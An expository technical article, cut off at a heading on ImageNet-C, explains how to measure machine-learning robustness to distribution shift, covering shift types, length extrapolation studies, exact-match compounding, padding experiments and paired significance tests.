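# Measuring robustness to distribution shift: controlled changes in length, noise and difficulty compared with test data selected by similarity

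## What a distribution shift is and how a shifted test set is made

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on new examples from the same source as its training data. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as a stated training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. The change from one distribution to the other is a distribution shift. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews encounters a shift when it classifies reviews of vacuum cleaners, or film reviews full of typing errors. The model is robust to the shift if it keeps performing well.

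A model is robust if it still answers correctly when the input is unusual. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a separate line of research on whether the model, or a monitor running alongside it, flags such inputs as unusual.

To measure robustness, evaluators need test data that differ from the training data. They can change something about ordinary test data, or they can select existing data that are very unlike the training data. The choice affects what they can conclude from a drop in the score.

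### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The first factor describes which inputs turn up and how often. The second describes which answer is correct for a given input.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, but not the probability of each label given an input, $P(y \mid x)$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, made two shifts of this kind for classifiers trained on IMDb film reviews, one by mixing in customer reviews from another dataset and the other by mixing in corrupted text. In both cases the wording is unfamiliar, but praise still indicates a positive review. One of their classifiers scored 87.6% on ordinary IMDb reviews, 78.9%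 on the set with customer reviews and 75.0% on the set with corrupted text. Half of each shifted set was ordinary data, so these figures understate the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar text. If accuracy on the ordinary half stayed at 87.6%, accuracy on the other half was roughly 70% for customer reviews and 62% for corrupted text.

Label shift is easier to see with the product written the other way round, as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. Here $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed: positive reviews read as they always did, but there are more of them. Zhang and colleagues sampled IMDb reviews at 80% positive and 20% negative, and accuracy hardly moved, to 88.0%. That is what one would expect from a classifier about equally good on both classes, because overall accuracy is just the average of the two class accuracies, weighted by how common each class is. (Label shift does generally alter $P(y \mid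 x)$ too, by Bayes' rule. An ambiguous review is more likely to be positive when most reviews are.)

Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, so the same input can have a different label. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but a compliment to mascara. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on natural language processing, gives this example but confusingly calls the case "label shift". Papers in the field use these terms inconsistently, so readers have to check each paper's definitions.

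Concept shift makes a robustness test hard to interpret, because it is unclear what a model should do when the same input has one correct answer in training and the opposite one at test time. Evaluators therefore try to hold $P(y \mid x)$ fixed, or they restore it by adding a cue to the input, such as the product category, which turns the concept shift into a covariate shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, treat perturbed text, text from new domains and text built to defeat shortcuts all as covariate shifts. For perturbed text, this assumes that the edit did not change the correct answer. Natural changes of domain are even harder to classify, since they can change $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ together.

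### Support, interpolation and extrapolation

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability (or density) above zero, so it includes rare inputs but not impossible ones. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) separates "reweighted" shifts, in which test inputs lie in the training support but occur with different frequencies, from out-of-support shifts, which it calls extrapolation. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) likewise defines extrapolation as prediction on a domain larger than the training support. Interpolation is then prediction within the training support.

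Enough data will determine the right answer for inputs inside the support of the training distribution. Outside the support, $P(x) = 0$, so the training distribution does not define the conditional probability $P(y \mid x) = P(x,y)/P(x)$. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) illustrates this with networks whose training inputs took only the values 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those two values, but each behaved differently in between.

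*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the more general point that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree inside it to any chosen tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside. Its running example is the sine function on the interval from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine is almost the same curve there, off by about 0.007 at the edges, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A network trained on the interval has no evidence for preferring one continuation over the other, so the choice must depend on something other than the data, such as the architecture or the features the designers chose. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, for instance, networks with the common ReLU activation continued linear functions correctly when the training data covered enough directions, but generally failed on nonlinear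 functions.

A competing definition of extrapolation is geometric. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a sample falls inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest convex region that contains every training point, and extrapolates when it falls outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this definition works badly for modern data. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points. This result is a limit for large $d$, but applying the formula directly to 100 dimensions gives about 11 trillion points.

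Even in an embedding, most test images fall outside the training hull unless only a few dimensions are kept. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to an input, so that inputs the model treats as alike lie close together. Balestriero and colleagues took embeddings of ImageNet photographs from a pretrained vision network and kept a random selection of their 512 dimensions. The training hull contained 90% of the test images with 10 dimensions, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. These were ordinary test images, on which such networks do well, so being outside the hull does not mean that a model will fail. It does not make an input OOD either, as *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) also points out.

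The two definitions can conflict. In the earlier example, the values between 0 and 1 lie inside the hull but outside the support. Support is more useful for robustness testing, but nobody can inspect the support of "English text". It becomes usable when the training data have a strict limit on some measurable property. If no training text is longer than 512 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), a text of 600 tokens is outside the support, whatever it is about.

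### Changing a property or choosing by distance

A controlled shift changes a named property of the test data by a known amount. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robot arms, supplies a convenient notation:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}^{\phi} = \phi(\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}};\, \eta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$ is the original evaluation distribution, $\phi$ is a transformation and $\eta$ is its parameter. The transformation must preserve the task's objective and success criterion. For text, $\phi$ might insert typing errors, and $\eta$ would be the share of words with an error.

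In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a language model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories generated by GPT-4 that they expected to contain no typos. To make the shifted test data, they put a single typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words in every test story. The typos did not change the length of the text, so length could not explain a change in the model's behaviour. The model also read text character by character, which ruled out changes in tokenization as an explanation. In most language models, a misspelling breaks a word into different tokens, and a fall in performance could come from either the unfamiliar tokens or the misspelling itself.

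An evaluator can also control a property by splitting an existing corpus instead of editing it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* describes this as a rule $f(\tau)$ that assigns each example to training or test according to a property $\tau$, such as sentence length. This gives weaker control than editing because the evaluator does not control the examples' other properties. Long sentences in natural text, for example, also tend to differ from short ones in grammar and subject.

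To create a similarity-selected shift, the evaluator takes a training set and a pool of existing datasets for the same task, measures how far each dataset is from the training set, and keeps the distant ones as test sets. The out-of-distribution datasets in the BOSS benchmark for language models were chosen for their low embedding similarity. The distance measure can be quite simple. Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, drew 20 texts from each of two datasets, scored the similarity of all 400 cross-dataset pairs and averaged the scores.

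With a controlled shift, the evaluator knows before running any model which property changed and by how much, and has reason to think the correct answers still hold, though this needs checking. Li and colleagues note that word substitutions require constraints on meaning, and that researchers seldom use paraphrase in adversarial tests because accurate paraphrases are hard to generate. With a shift selected by similarity, the evaluator knows only the distance, and topic, length, style, difficulty and labelling conventions may all have changed in unknown proportions.

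Pokharel and Agrawal's own results show that the distance between datasets does not always explain why a model fails on new data. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on IMDb reviews. It scored 0.90 on IMDb, 0.87 on Yelp reviews and 0.17 on SST2, another sentiment dataset. They had balanced the classes where possible, so guessing should score about 0.5. A score of 0.17 means that the model separated positive from negative sentences fairly well but reversed the labels. The same reversal occurred in every pairing of SST2 with IMDb or Yelp. This looks like a mismatch in how the datasets code their labels, which no embedding distance between the texts would reveal. The best of their measures, Wasserstein distance, compares whole distributions, and it tracked performance in the expected direction for 10 of their 12 training sets. They did not settle what distance should count as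 out-of-distribution.

In exchange, the evaluator gets a more realistic test, because people wrote the texts for their own purposes and several properties change at once, as they do when a model goes into use. Whether results on artificial shifts predict results on natural ones has to be tested, and as of 2022 *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* had found very few studies that compared the two directly.

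### Out of which distribution?

A dataset is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to other data. For a model trained once on one dataset, that other data is the training set. A language model that was pretrained and then fine-tuned for a task has at least two possible reference datasets: the huge pretraining corpus and the smaller fine-tuning set.

Developers often do not disclose the pretraining corpus, so evaluators usually take the fine-tuning set as the reference. If they fine-tune a model on film reviews and test it on tweets, any distance measure will show a large shift. But the pretraining data may include millions of tweets, and then a good score reflects familiarity at least as much as robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when goals or hidden assumptions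 change.

Models that work from a prompt alone have no fine-tuning set to serve as the reference. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, instead used the worked examples in the prompt, and counted a shift when these came from a different domain than the test question. This definition is workable, but it is a much weaker sense of "training distribution". Many studies do not define a reference. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* has a category, "assumed shift", for papers that claim to test generalisation without establishing how the test data relate to the training data. It found that the share of such papers was rising, and attributed the trend mainly to large pretraining corpora that are often not public.

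One remedy is to measure the overlap between test and training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, compared its OOD images with the training corpora of open-source models. It estimated, at 95% confidence, that at least 90% of those models have an overlap rate of no more than 5%. Outsiders cannot measure the overlap for closed models, so *OODBench* infers it from the open ones. The other remedy, used in *At the Edge of Understanding*, is to train a small model from scratch on data one controls. This establishes what the model has seen, but only for a toy model.

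### Source drop and target drop

Even with the reference settled, a lower score on new data has two possible explanations. The model may have failed to carry over what it learned, or the new data may be harder. Suppose a model scores 90 on its own domain and 70 on a new one. The difference, 20 points, is the source drop, and most papers report only this. If a model trained on the new domain scores 72 there, the target drop is 72 minus 70, or 2 points. Training on the original domain instead of the new one therefore accounts for only 2 of the 20 points lost, and the other 18 reflect a harder domain.

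Calderon and colleagues, who proposed the pair of measures, write the relation as

$$\underbrace{SS - ST}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{TT - ST}_{\text{target drop}} + (SS - TT)$$

where $SS$ is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, $TT$ the score of one trained and tested on the target domain, and $ST$ the score of the source-trained model on the target. The last term is the difference in difficulty, and it has nothing to do with transfer. Their illustration uses three domains, A, B and C, on which home-trained models score 90, 80 and 70:

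| Shift | $SS$ | $ST$ | $TT$ | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The first two rows have the same source drop, but in the second the visiting model beats the local one. In the third row, the visiting model's score rises by 15 points but is still 5 points below the local model's, a gap that the source drop alone doesn't show.

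Calderon and colleagues observed all four patterns in a study of more than 14,000 domain shifts, with 21 models and seven language tasks. For fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between the source drop and the difference in difficulty was 0.53 in sentiment analysis, 0.91 in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and 0.98 in question generation. These correlations are partly built in, because the difference in difficulty is a term in the source drop. They are still a good reason to distrust a large source drop on a test set assembled to be hard.

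In the same study, Calderon and colleagues measured the distance between two domains by comparing their word frequencies. In sentiment analysis, this distance correlated more strongly with the target drop, which reflects the failure of transfer (0.73), than with the source drop, which is the raw fall in score (0.43). In question answering it correlated with neither (0.02 and −0.02), but the average drop there was under one point, so there was little to predict.

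Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled data from the new domain to train a second model, and such data is often unavailable. The second model is also an imperfect reference point, since it may have learned quirks of the new dataset that raise its score without making it better at the task.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to divide up the fall that needs only enough labelled target data to evaluate a model. Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the target distribution, and $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ the model's expected loss at input $x$ under each. They construct a shared distribution $S$, concentrated on inputs common in both, and write the increase in loss as a sum of three terms:

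$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts employment, trained on people in West Virginia, where it is 70% accurate, and applied in Maryland, where it is 61% accurate. The first term is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model was already often wrong in West Virginia. The middle term is large if people with the same characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, which is concept shift. The last term is large if the model does badly on kinds of people that were rare or absent in West Virginia. To find $S$, they train a classifier to predict which state a person comes from and give most weight to the people whose state it cannot predict. The middle term can compare the states only where their supports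 overlap. Elsewhere, $R_P(x)$ does not exist, so the last term includes any change in $P(y \mid x)$ along with the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

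## Testing on longer inputs than the model was trained on

Length is the simplest property to shift because evaluators can count it. They train a model only on examples up to a maximum length and test it on longer examples of the same task. They plot accuracy against length and mark the training limit on the curve. Performance beyond the limit is length extrapolation, which many papers call length generalisation. Every example beyond the limit is outside the training support, so it is certainly out of distribution.

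*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a model must translate into sequences of actions. Its length split puts short action sequences in the training set and long ones in the test set, and the recurrent networks of the time failed on most of the long ones. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that language models of every size tested did poorly on longer problems after fine-tuning on short ones. Prompting the models to write out intermediate steps helped a great deal.

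### Four kinds of length

"Length" can mean the number of tokens in the input, the size of the numbers or objects in the problem, the number of reasoning steps, or the number of tokens in the answer. Adding longer numbers increases all four, so a fall in accuracy on long sums does not reveal which one caused it. (Long sums are also harder, and difficulty is a variable in its own right.) An evaluator can vary each kind of length alone:

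- To lengthen only the input, put irrelevant text around an unchanged problem.
- To enlarge only the operands, write every number at the same width with leading zeros and vary how many digits are significant.
- To add only reasoning steps, keep the input and answer the same size and ask for more operations on the input.
- To lengthen only the answer, use instructions that multiply. In SCAN, "jump around left thrice" is four words long and requires 24 actions.

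*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) varied the number of steps with a task called $k$-hop induction. The model starts at the last symbol of a sequence, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that symbol, and moves to the symbol just after it. It repeats this $k$ times and reports the symbol it lands on, so the answer is always a single symbol. Small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) learned one hop at every sequence length up to 256. They learned two hops only for sequences of 8 symbols, and never learned three. Each model was trained and tested at the same length, so the failures came from the extra steps, not from extrapolation.

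### Holding the task constant

In some tasks, longer inputs also introduce names the model has never seen. A model tested on a bigger maze grid, for example, may fail only because some squares have new names. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, therefore kept the grid at 8 by 8 and varied how many of its squares the maze used. Altabaa and colleagues had the same problem with a task in which the model reads off the symbol at a stated position. They asked only about the first 20 positions, so a longer input contained more symbols but no new position names. This better isolates the effect of length, but it also narrows the test, since the model never has to find the 200th symbol.

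The balance of correct answers can change with length too. Suppose the task is to say whether every bit in a string is 1. If the bits are fair coin flips, the answer is almost always "no" for long strings, so a model can score nearly 100% by always answering "no". To keep the two answers equally common, Altabaa and colleagues made each bit a 1 with probability $2^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the length of the string. This probability is 92% at 8 bits and 99.7% at 256, so longer strings have a higher proportion of 1s on average. With independent bits, the proportion of 1s and the balance of answers can't both stay fixed as length changes.

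The majority task used by Altabaa and colleagues is to determine whether at least half of the bits in an input are 1, so ties count as yes. A model that always answers "yes" is right 64% of the time at 8 bits and 52% at 256, because ties become rarer. Its accuracy therefore falls with length even though its answer never changes. They correct for this with a normalised score, $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of the best constant answer at that length.

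### Three recent protocols

Cai, Lee and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. These models failed on longer numbers. When they also trained the same kind of model on related tasks of up to 32 digits, such as adding digit by digit without carrying, some models could add numbers of up to 32 digits, although they had never seen addition beyond 16. Other models could not, even though all five runs used the same data and differed only in their random initial weights. Accuracy between 17 and 32 digits also fluctuated during training.

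In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly so that longer problems can get more passes. They trained on lengths below 20 and tested at lengths from 20 to 60 in steps of 5. Ordinary transformers learned binary addition in the training range, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond it. Some looped models still added correctly at much longer lengths, while others with similar accuracy in the training range failed just beyond it.

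Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments on the same suite of tasks. In the first, they trained and tested small transformers at the same length, for lengths up to 256. In the second, they trained other small transformers on lengths 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256. In the third, they tested five pretrained language models on lengths 8 to 128.

| Study | Training lengths | Longer test lengths | Training runs | Scoring |
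|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, Lee and colleagues (addition) | 1–16; related tasks up to 32 | 17–36 | 5 | whole answer must match |
| Kuo and colleagues | below 20 | 20–60 | 32 for addition, 18 for other tasks | whole answer and end marker must match |
| Altabaa and colleagues | 8–32 | 48–256 | 5 for each of 27 architectures | whole answer must match |

Altabaa and colleagues' extrapolation results can be interpreted because a same-length experiment establishes whether a model can learn the long problems at all. The locally trained model serves the same purpose in the target drop. On parity (is the number of 1s odd?), their transformers failed even to fit the training data, so their failure at greater lengths is not evidence about extrapolation. Transformers learned bracket matching with limited nesting at every length when they trained on that length, but models trained on short strings did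 not extrapolate to 256 pairs of brackets. On majority, transformers learned the task at every length when they trained on that length, and models trained on short inputs also extrapolated to longer ones.

The studies also summarise their runs in different ways. Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved if any one run, in any of the 27 architectures, scores at least 90% at every length up to 256. By this rule, transformers solved bracket matching with one bracket type and unlimited nesting, because one run in one architecture met the threshold. This shows that training can find such a solution, but anyone who trains a single model should expect it to fail. Kuo and colleagues report the average and spread over runs, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

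The experiment on pretrained models measures how accuracy changes with length. It does not strictly test length extrapolation, because the models' maximum training length is unknown. With reasoning switched off, the models succeeded reliably at length 128 only when they had to detect a single item in a list. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 (August 2025) solved most of the tasks up to length 128. The exceptions included bracket matching and binary addition, which both require long answers.

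### How exact-match scoring exaggerates the fall

All three protocols require the whole answer to be right. This makes accuracy fall with length even in a model whose individual steps are as reliable as ever. If each token is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then an answer of $m$ tokens is entirely correct with probability

$$E(m) = p^m$$

If a model gets 99% of tokens right at both lengths, its exact match score is 82% on 20-token outputs and 37% on 100-token outputs. Its error rate per token is constant, but a plot of the exact match scores looks like a failure to extrapolate.

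One remedy is to score each step separately. The evaluator should supply the correct answer up to that step, since otherwise one skipped digit moves all the later digits out of place and they count as errors too. The other remedy is to keep exact match and compare it with the curve that constant error predicts. If the model scores $E(m_0)$ on answers of $m_0$ tokens, the prediction for $m$ tokens is

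$$E(m) = E(m_0)^{m/m_0}$$

Only a fall below this curve is evidence that the steps themselves have become less reliable.

Published figures allow a rough check of whether a constant error rate per token explains the drop in accuracy on longer inputs. The best looped models of Kuo and colleagues scored at least 90% on average when adding 30-digit binary numbers. That answer has 32 tokens, including the end marker, and the answer for 60 digits has 62. If the error rate per token stayed constant, accuracy would be about 82% at 60 digits and higher at every shorter length. The models averaged 45% over lengths 20 to 60, so they did get worse at the individual steps. Compounding errors also cannot explain a collapse just past the training limit. Cai, Lee and colleagues tested on 1,024 examples. A model that gets all of them right at 16 digits has, with 95% confidence, an exact-match error below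 about 0.3%, and compounding over twice the length should raise that to no more than 0.6%.

Compounding matters more for the bracket results of Altabaa and colleagues. Their models had to list the permitted next symbols at $2n+1$ places in a string of $n$ bracket pairs. A model that is right at 99.9% of places would get 94% of strings fully correct at 32 pairs, above the 90% pass threshold, but only 60% at 256 pairs. To pass at 256 pairs, it can make only about one error per 4,900 places. Some of the failures on these tasks could therefore come from a small, constant error rate, and the pass-or-fail grades cannot distinguish them from failures where the model became less accurate on longer strings. Tasks with a one-symbol answer, such as majority, avoid this problem.

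The independence assumption is only an approximation. Errors often cluster in the same few answers, and then exact match falls more slowly than $p^m$. A model may also make more errors when its input includes its own earlier mistakes, which makes exact match fall faster. When the two remedies disagree, the per-step score with correct earlier steps is the better guide to whether accuracy on a single step depends on length.

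### Position codes

Most transformers get the order of their input tokens from a position code, a signal that depends on where a token is or how far apart two tokens are. If no training text was longer than 32 tokens, the model was not trained on the code for position 33, so it may fail on longer inputs even if it has learned the right procedure.

Altabaa and colleagues tested nine ways of handling position, and none worked for every task. Fixed wave-shaped codes worked on longer inputs when the model had to look up a symbol at a stated position. Codes for relative distance worked for one-hop induction. Only a model with no explicit position code succeeded on brackets with unlimited nesting. It could still get some information about order because each token can attend only to earlier tokens. Cai, Lee and colleagues found that addition benefited much more from longer related tasks with rotary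 codes, which many current language models use, than with no position code. A failure with one position code is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

A control experiment by Cai, Lee and colleagues helps to separate two possible causes of failure on longer inputs: unfamiliar positions and not having learned the procedure. They replaced the related tasks with an unrelated one that used the same format as addition but only required the model to copy the first number. The model still saw long inputs, which gave it practice with the later positions, but it no longer extrapolated on addition. Unfamiliar positions therefore can't have been the whole reason for the failure.

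### Stopping points

A model also learns when to end its answer. If no training answer was longer than 20 tokens, the model may stop too early when a longer answer is needed, even if every digit so far is correct. Exact match scores this as zero. Evaluators can check for early stopping by preventing the model from ending its answer before the correct length and scoring only the digits.

Looped transformers have a related problem, because they need some way to choose how many times to run the loop. Kuo and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by scoring each model in two ways. Policy accuracy uses the stopping rule the model would use in practice. Oracle accuracy counts an example as solved if the answer is correct after any number of passes, from one up to slightly more than the length of the input. The oracle requires knowing the correct answer, so it can be used as a diagnostic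 but not deployed.

The gap between oracle and policy accuracy was often large. In one task, the model had to list the distinct symbols of a sequence in order of first appearance. Models trained with a fixed 20 passes reached 66% oracle accuracy beyond the training lengths, but their policy accuracy, which is all an ordinary length test would have recorded, was only about 24%. In many cases the model produced the correct answer on some pass but stopped before or after it.

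Varying the number of passes at random during training reduced this gap to between 1.3 and 4.4 points on all four tasks, but it did not always improve extrapolation. On copying, oracle accuracy was 69% with a schedule that matched the number of passes to input length and 56% with the random schedule. Policy accuracy rose from 44% to 54%, so either measure alone would mislead a reader about the other.

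### Padding an unchanged problem

Natural long texts also differ from short ones in content, and questions about them tend to draw on more facts. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, criticised long-text benchmarks for varying the length and the task together. They instead started from a short problem and surrounded it with irrelevant text. The relevant passages stay the same at every length, and the evaluator controls where they appear. The added text must not contradict them.

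"Same Task, More Tokens" (Levy et al., 2024) tested five models on 300 true-or-false problems, each of which required combining two facts. It padded them to between 250 and 3,000 tokens, and average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68 as the inputs got longer. Unexpectedly, text from unrelated books generally lowered accuracy more than passages from other problems of the same kind. Accuracy fell even when the padding consisted of copies of the relevant passages, so irrelevant text alone could not explain the drop. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and accepted inputs far longer than 3,000 tokens. Padding tests of this kind measure sensitivity to length within the range that a model supports, not extrapolation beyond it.

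*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models fail on long inputs because they can't find the relevant text. The researchers put the problem first, the padding in the middle and the question last. With 30,000 tokens of padding, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B still recited 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Results for larger commercial models were uneven. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics, and Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on the knowledge test.

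In the strictest version of their test, Du and colleagues hid the padding from the model entirely but kept the position numbers as if it were there. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone lowers accuracy. Liu (2026) disputes this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Hidden padding leaves an empty gap of thousands of positions, which a model never encounters in training. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in neutral text and asked for the code. At 32,000 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time when it could see the padding and 48% to 54% when the padding was hidden. Hiding the padding therefore tests how a model handles unusual positions and does not isolate the effect of length.

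Liu's claim that competing statements lower accuracy needs qualifying, because some of those statements contradicted the correct answer. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the padding consisted of statements in the same format. Some gave codes for other things, but others gave a different code for the thing in the question, so the text contained two or more answers and nothing marked one as correct. A model that picked among them at random would be right half the time with one conflicting code and less often with more, so part of the fall comes from questions with no single correct answer. Levy and colleagues' rule against contradictory padding prevents this problem. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens with no such conflict, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

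Liu also tested only small models, and only on a lookup task, so the results don't show whether neutral text harms reasoning. On the multiple-choice test, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Blank space was by far the most harmful padding for this model, even though it looks the most neutral. Evaluators should try several kinds of padding before they attribute a fall in score to length.

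In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put text from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad mathematics problems to test more recent models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
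| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models scored lower, by 2.5 to 9.8 points, though with 400 problems the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. They also reasoned less, mostly because they did less checking after finding a first answer. They did not seem confused by the plays used as padding, which they briefly dismissed as irrelevant. To confirm that the padding shortened the reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of reasoning from one model, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when it also contained 16,000 tokens of padding. Changing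 only the input length can therefore change how much a model reasons, so a padding test on such models should report both the input length and the number of reasoning steps.

These results are from spring 2026 and do not cover the flagship models of that autumn. Moderate amounts of irrelevant text lowered the tested models' scores on hard problems by a few points, but the drop varied a lot between models and tasks. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the same padding left Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score at 89.6% and lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 78.3% to 57.6%.

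### Success at twice the training length

A length test can show that a model's procedure depends on length if performance falls below the constant-error curve even after the evaluator has accounted for position encodings, stopping points and changes in the task. Success is harder to interpret, because a model that still works at twice its training length might have learned a procedure that works at any length, or one that would fail on somewhat longer inputs.

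Cai, Lee and colleagues trained models on addition alongside related tasks with longer examples. The successful models could add numbers twice as long as those in their addition training, but accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, the length of the longest related-task examples. A test that stopped at 32 digits would have missed this limit and suggested that the models had learned to add. The same researchers fine-tuned successive versions of a small language model on short sums, and the versions with more pretraining extrapolated further. Pretrained models have seen long texts of many kinds, so the longest example in the fine-tuning set is not the longest input they have learned from.

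Even without related tasks, random test examples can miss the flaw in a procedure. Take binary addition, and suppose a model works out each carry by looking back only 10 places. If it finds nothing there that settles the matter, it assumes that there is no carry. The shortcut fails only when a carry starts at some place (both bits are 1, probability 1/4) and then passes through at least 10 more places (the two bits differ, probability 1/2 each). For two random $n$-bit numbers, the chance of a wrong sum is at most

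$$\frac{n-10}{4 \cdot 2^{10}}$$

A model that used the shortcut would fail on 0.24% of random sums at 20 bits and 0.73% at 40 bits. It would therefore score above 99% at twice its training length, and still above 95% at 200 bits. Yet it would always fail to add 1 to a number made of eleven 1s. Testing sums with long carries would expose the shortcut at once, at a length well within the training range, while testing longer random sums would expose it very slowly.

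## Testing on inputs with injected changes

A perturbation is an edit that changes the form of a test input while the evaluator still knows the correct answer. Adding fog to a photograph or a typing error to a question should not change the answer. If the edit changes the numbers in a word problem, the evaluator can recompute the answer.

These tests run the model on each item twice, once clean and once perturbed, so each item serves as its own control. Both versions have the same topic, source and labelling conventions, so these can't explain a fall in the score. The main weakness of such tests is that an edit can make an item harder or accidentally change its correct answer.

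### A paired test

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items, each in a clean and a perturbed version. It gets 60 items right only in the clean version and 40 right only in the perturbed version. The other 900 have the same result in both. The model gets 20 fewer items right when they are perturbed, so its accuracy falls by 2 percentage points.

If the edit made no difference on average, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. McNemar's test measures how far the two counts, $b$ and $c$, depart from an even split:

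$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.046. An exact calculation, which treats the 100 changes as coin flips, gives 0.057, so the drop is borderline at the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to just below 4 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the two accuracies were 80% and 78%, treating them as results on two unrelated sets of 1,000 items would give a p-value of 0.27, because that comparison has to allow for one set being harder by chance.

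Many language models pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the question doesn't. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore argue against comparing one output from the clean input with one from the perturbed input. They sample many outputs for each input and measure how similar the clean outputs are to each other and to the perturbed outputs. They then shuffle the outputs between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. Their method detects changes in meaning, but a changed answer may still be right.

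Randomness in a model's answers also inflates both counts in McNemar's test. If 160 items change from right to wrong and 140 from wrong to right, the drop is still 2 points, but the p-value rises to 0.25. Averaging several answers per item reduces this noise.

McNemar's test also assumes that items are independent. Many benchmarks generate dozens of variants from one template, which tend to succeed or fail together. If the 100 changes were 20 groups of five variants, with 12 groups getting worse and 8 getting better, the statistic would be 0.8 and the p-value 0.37.

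### Severity and the ImageNet-C score

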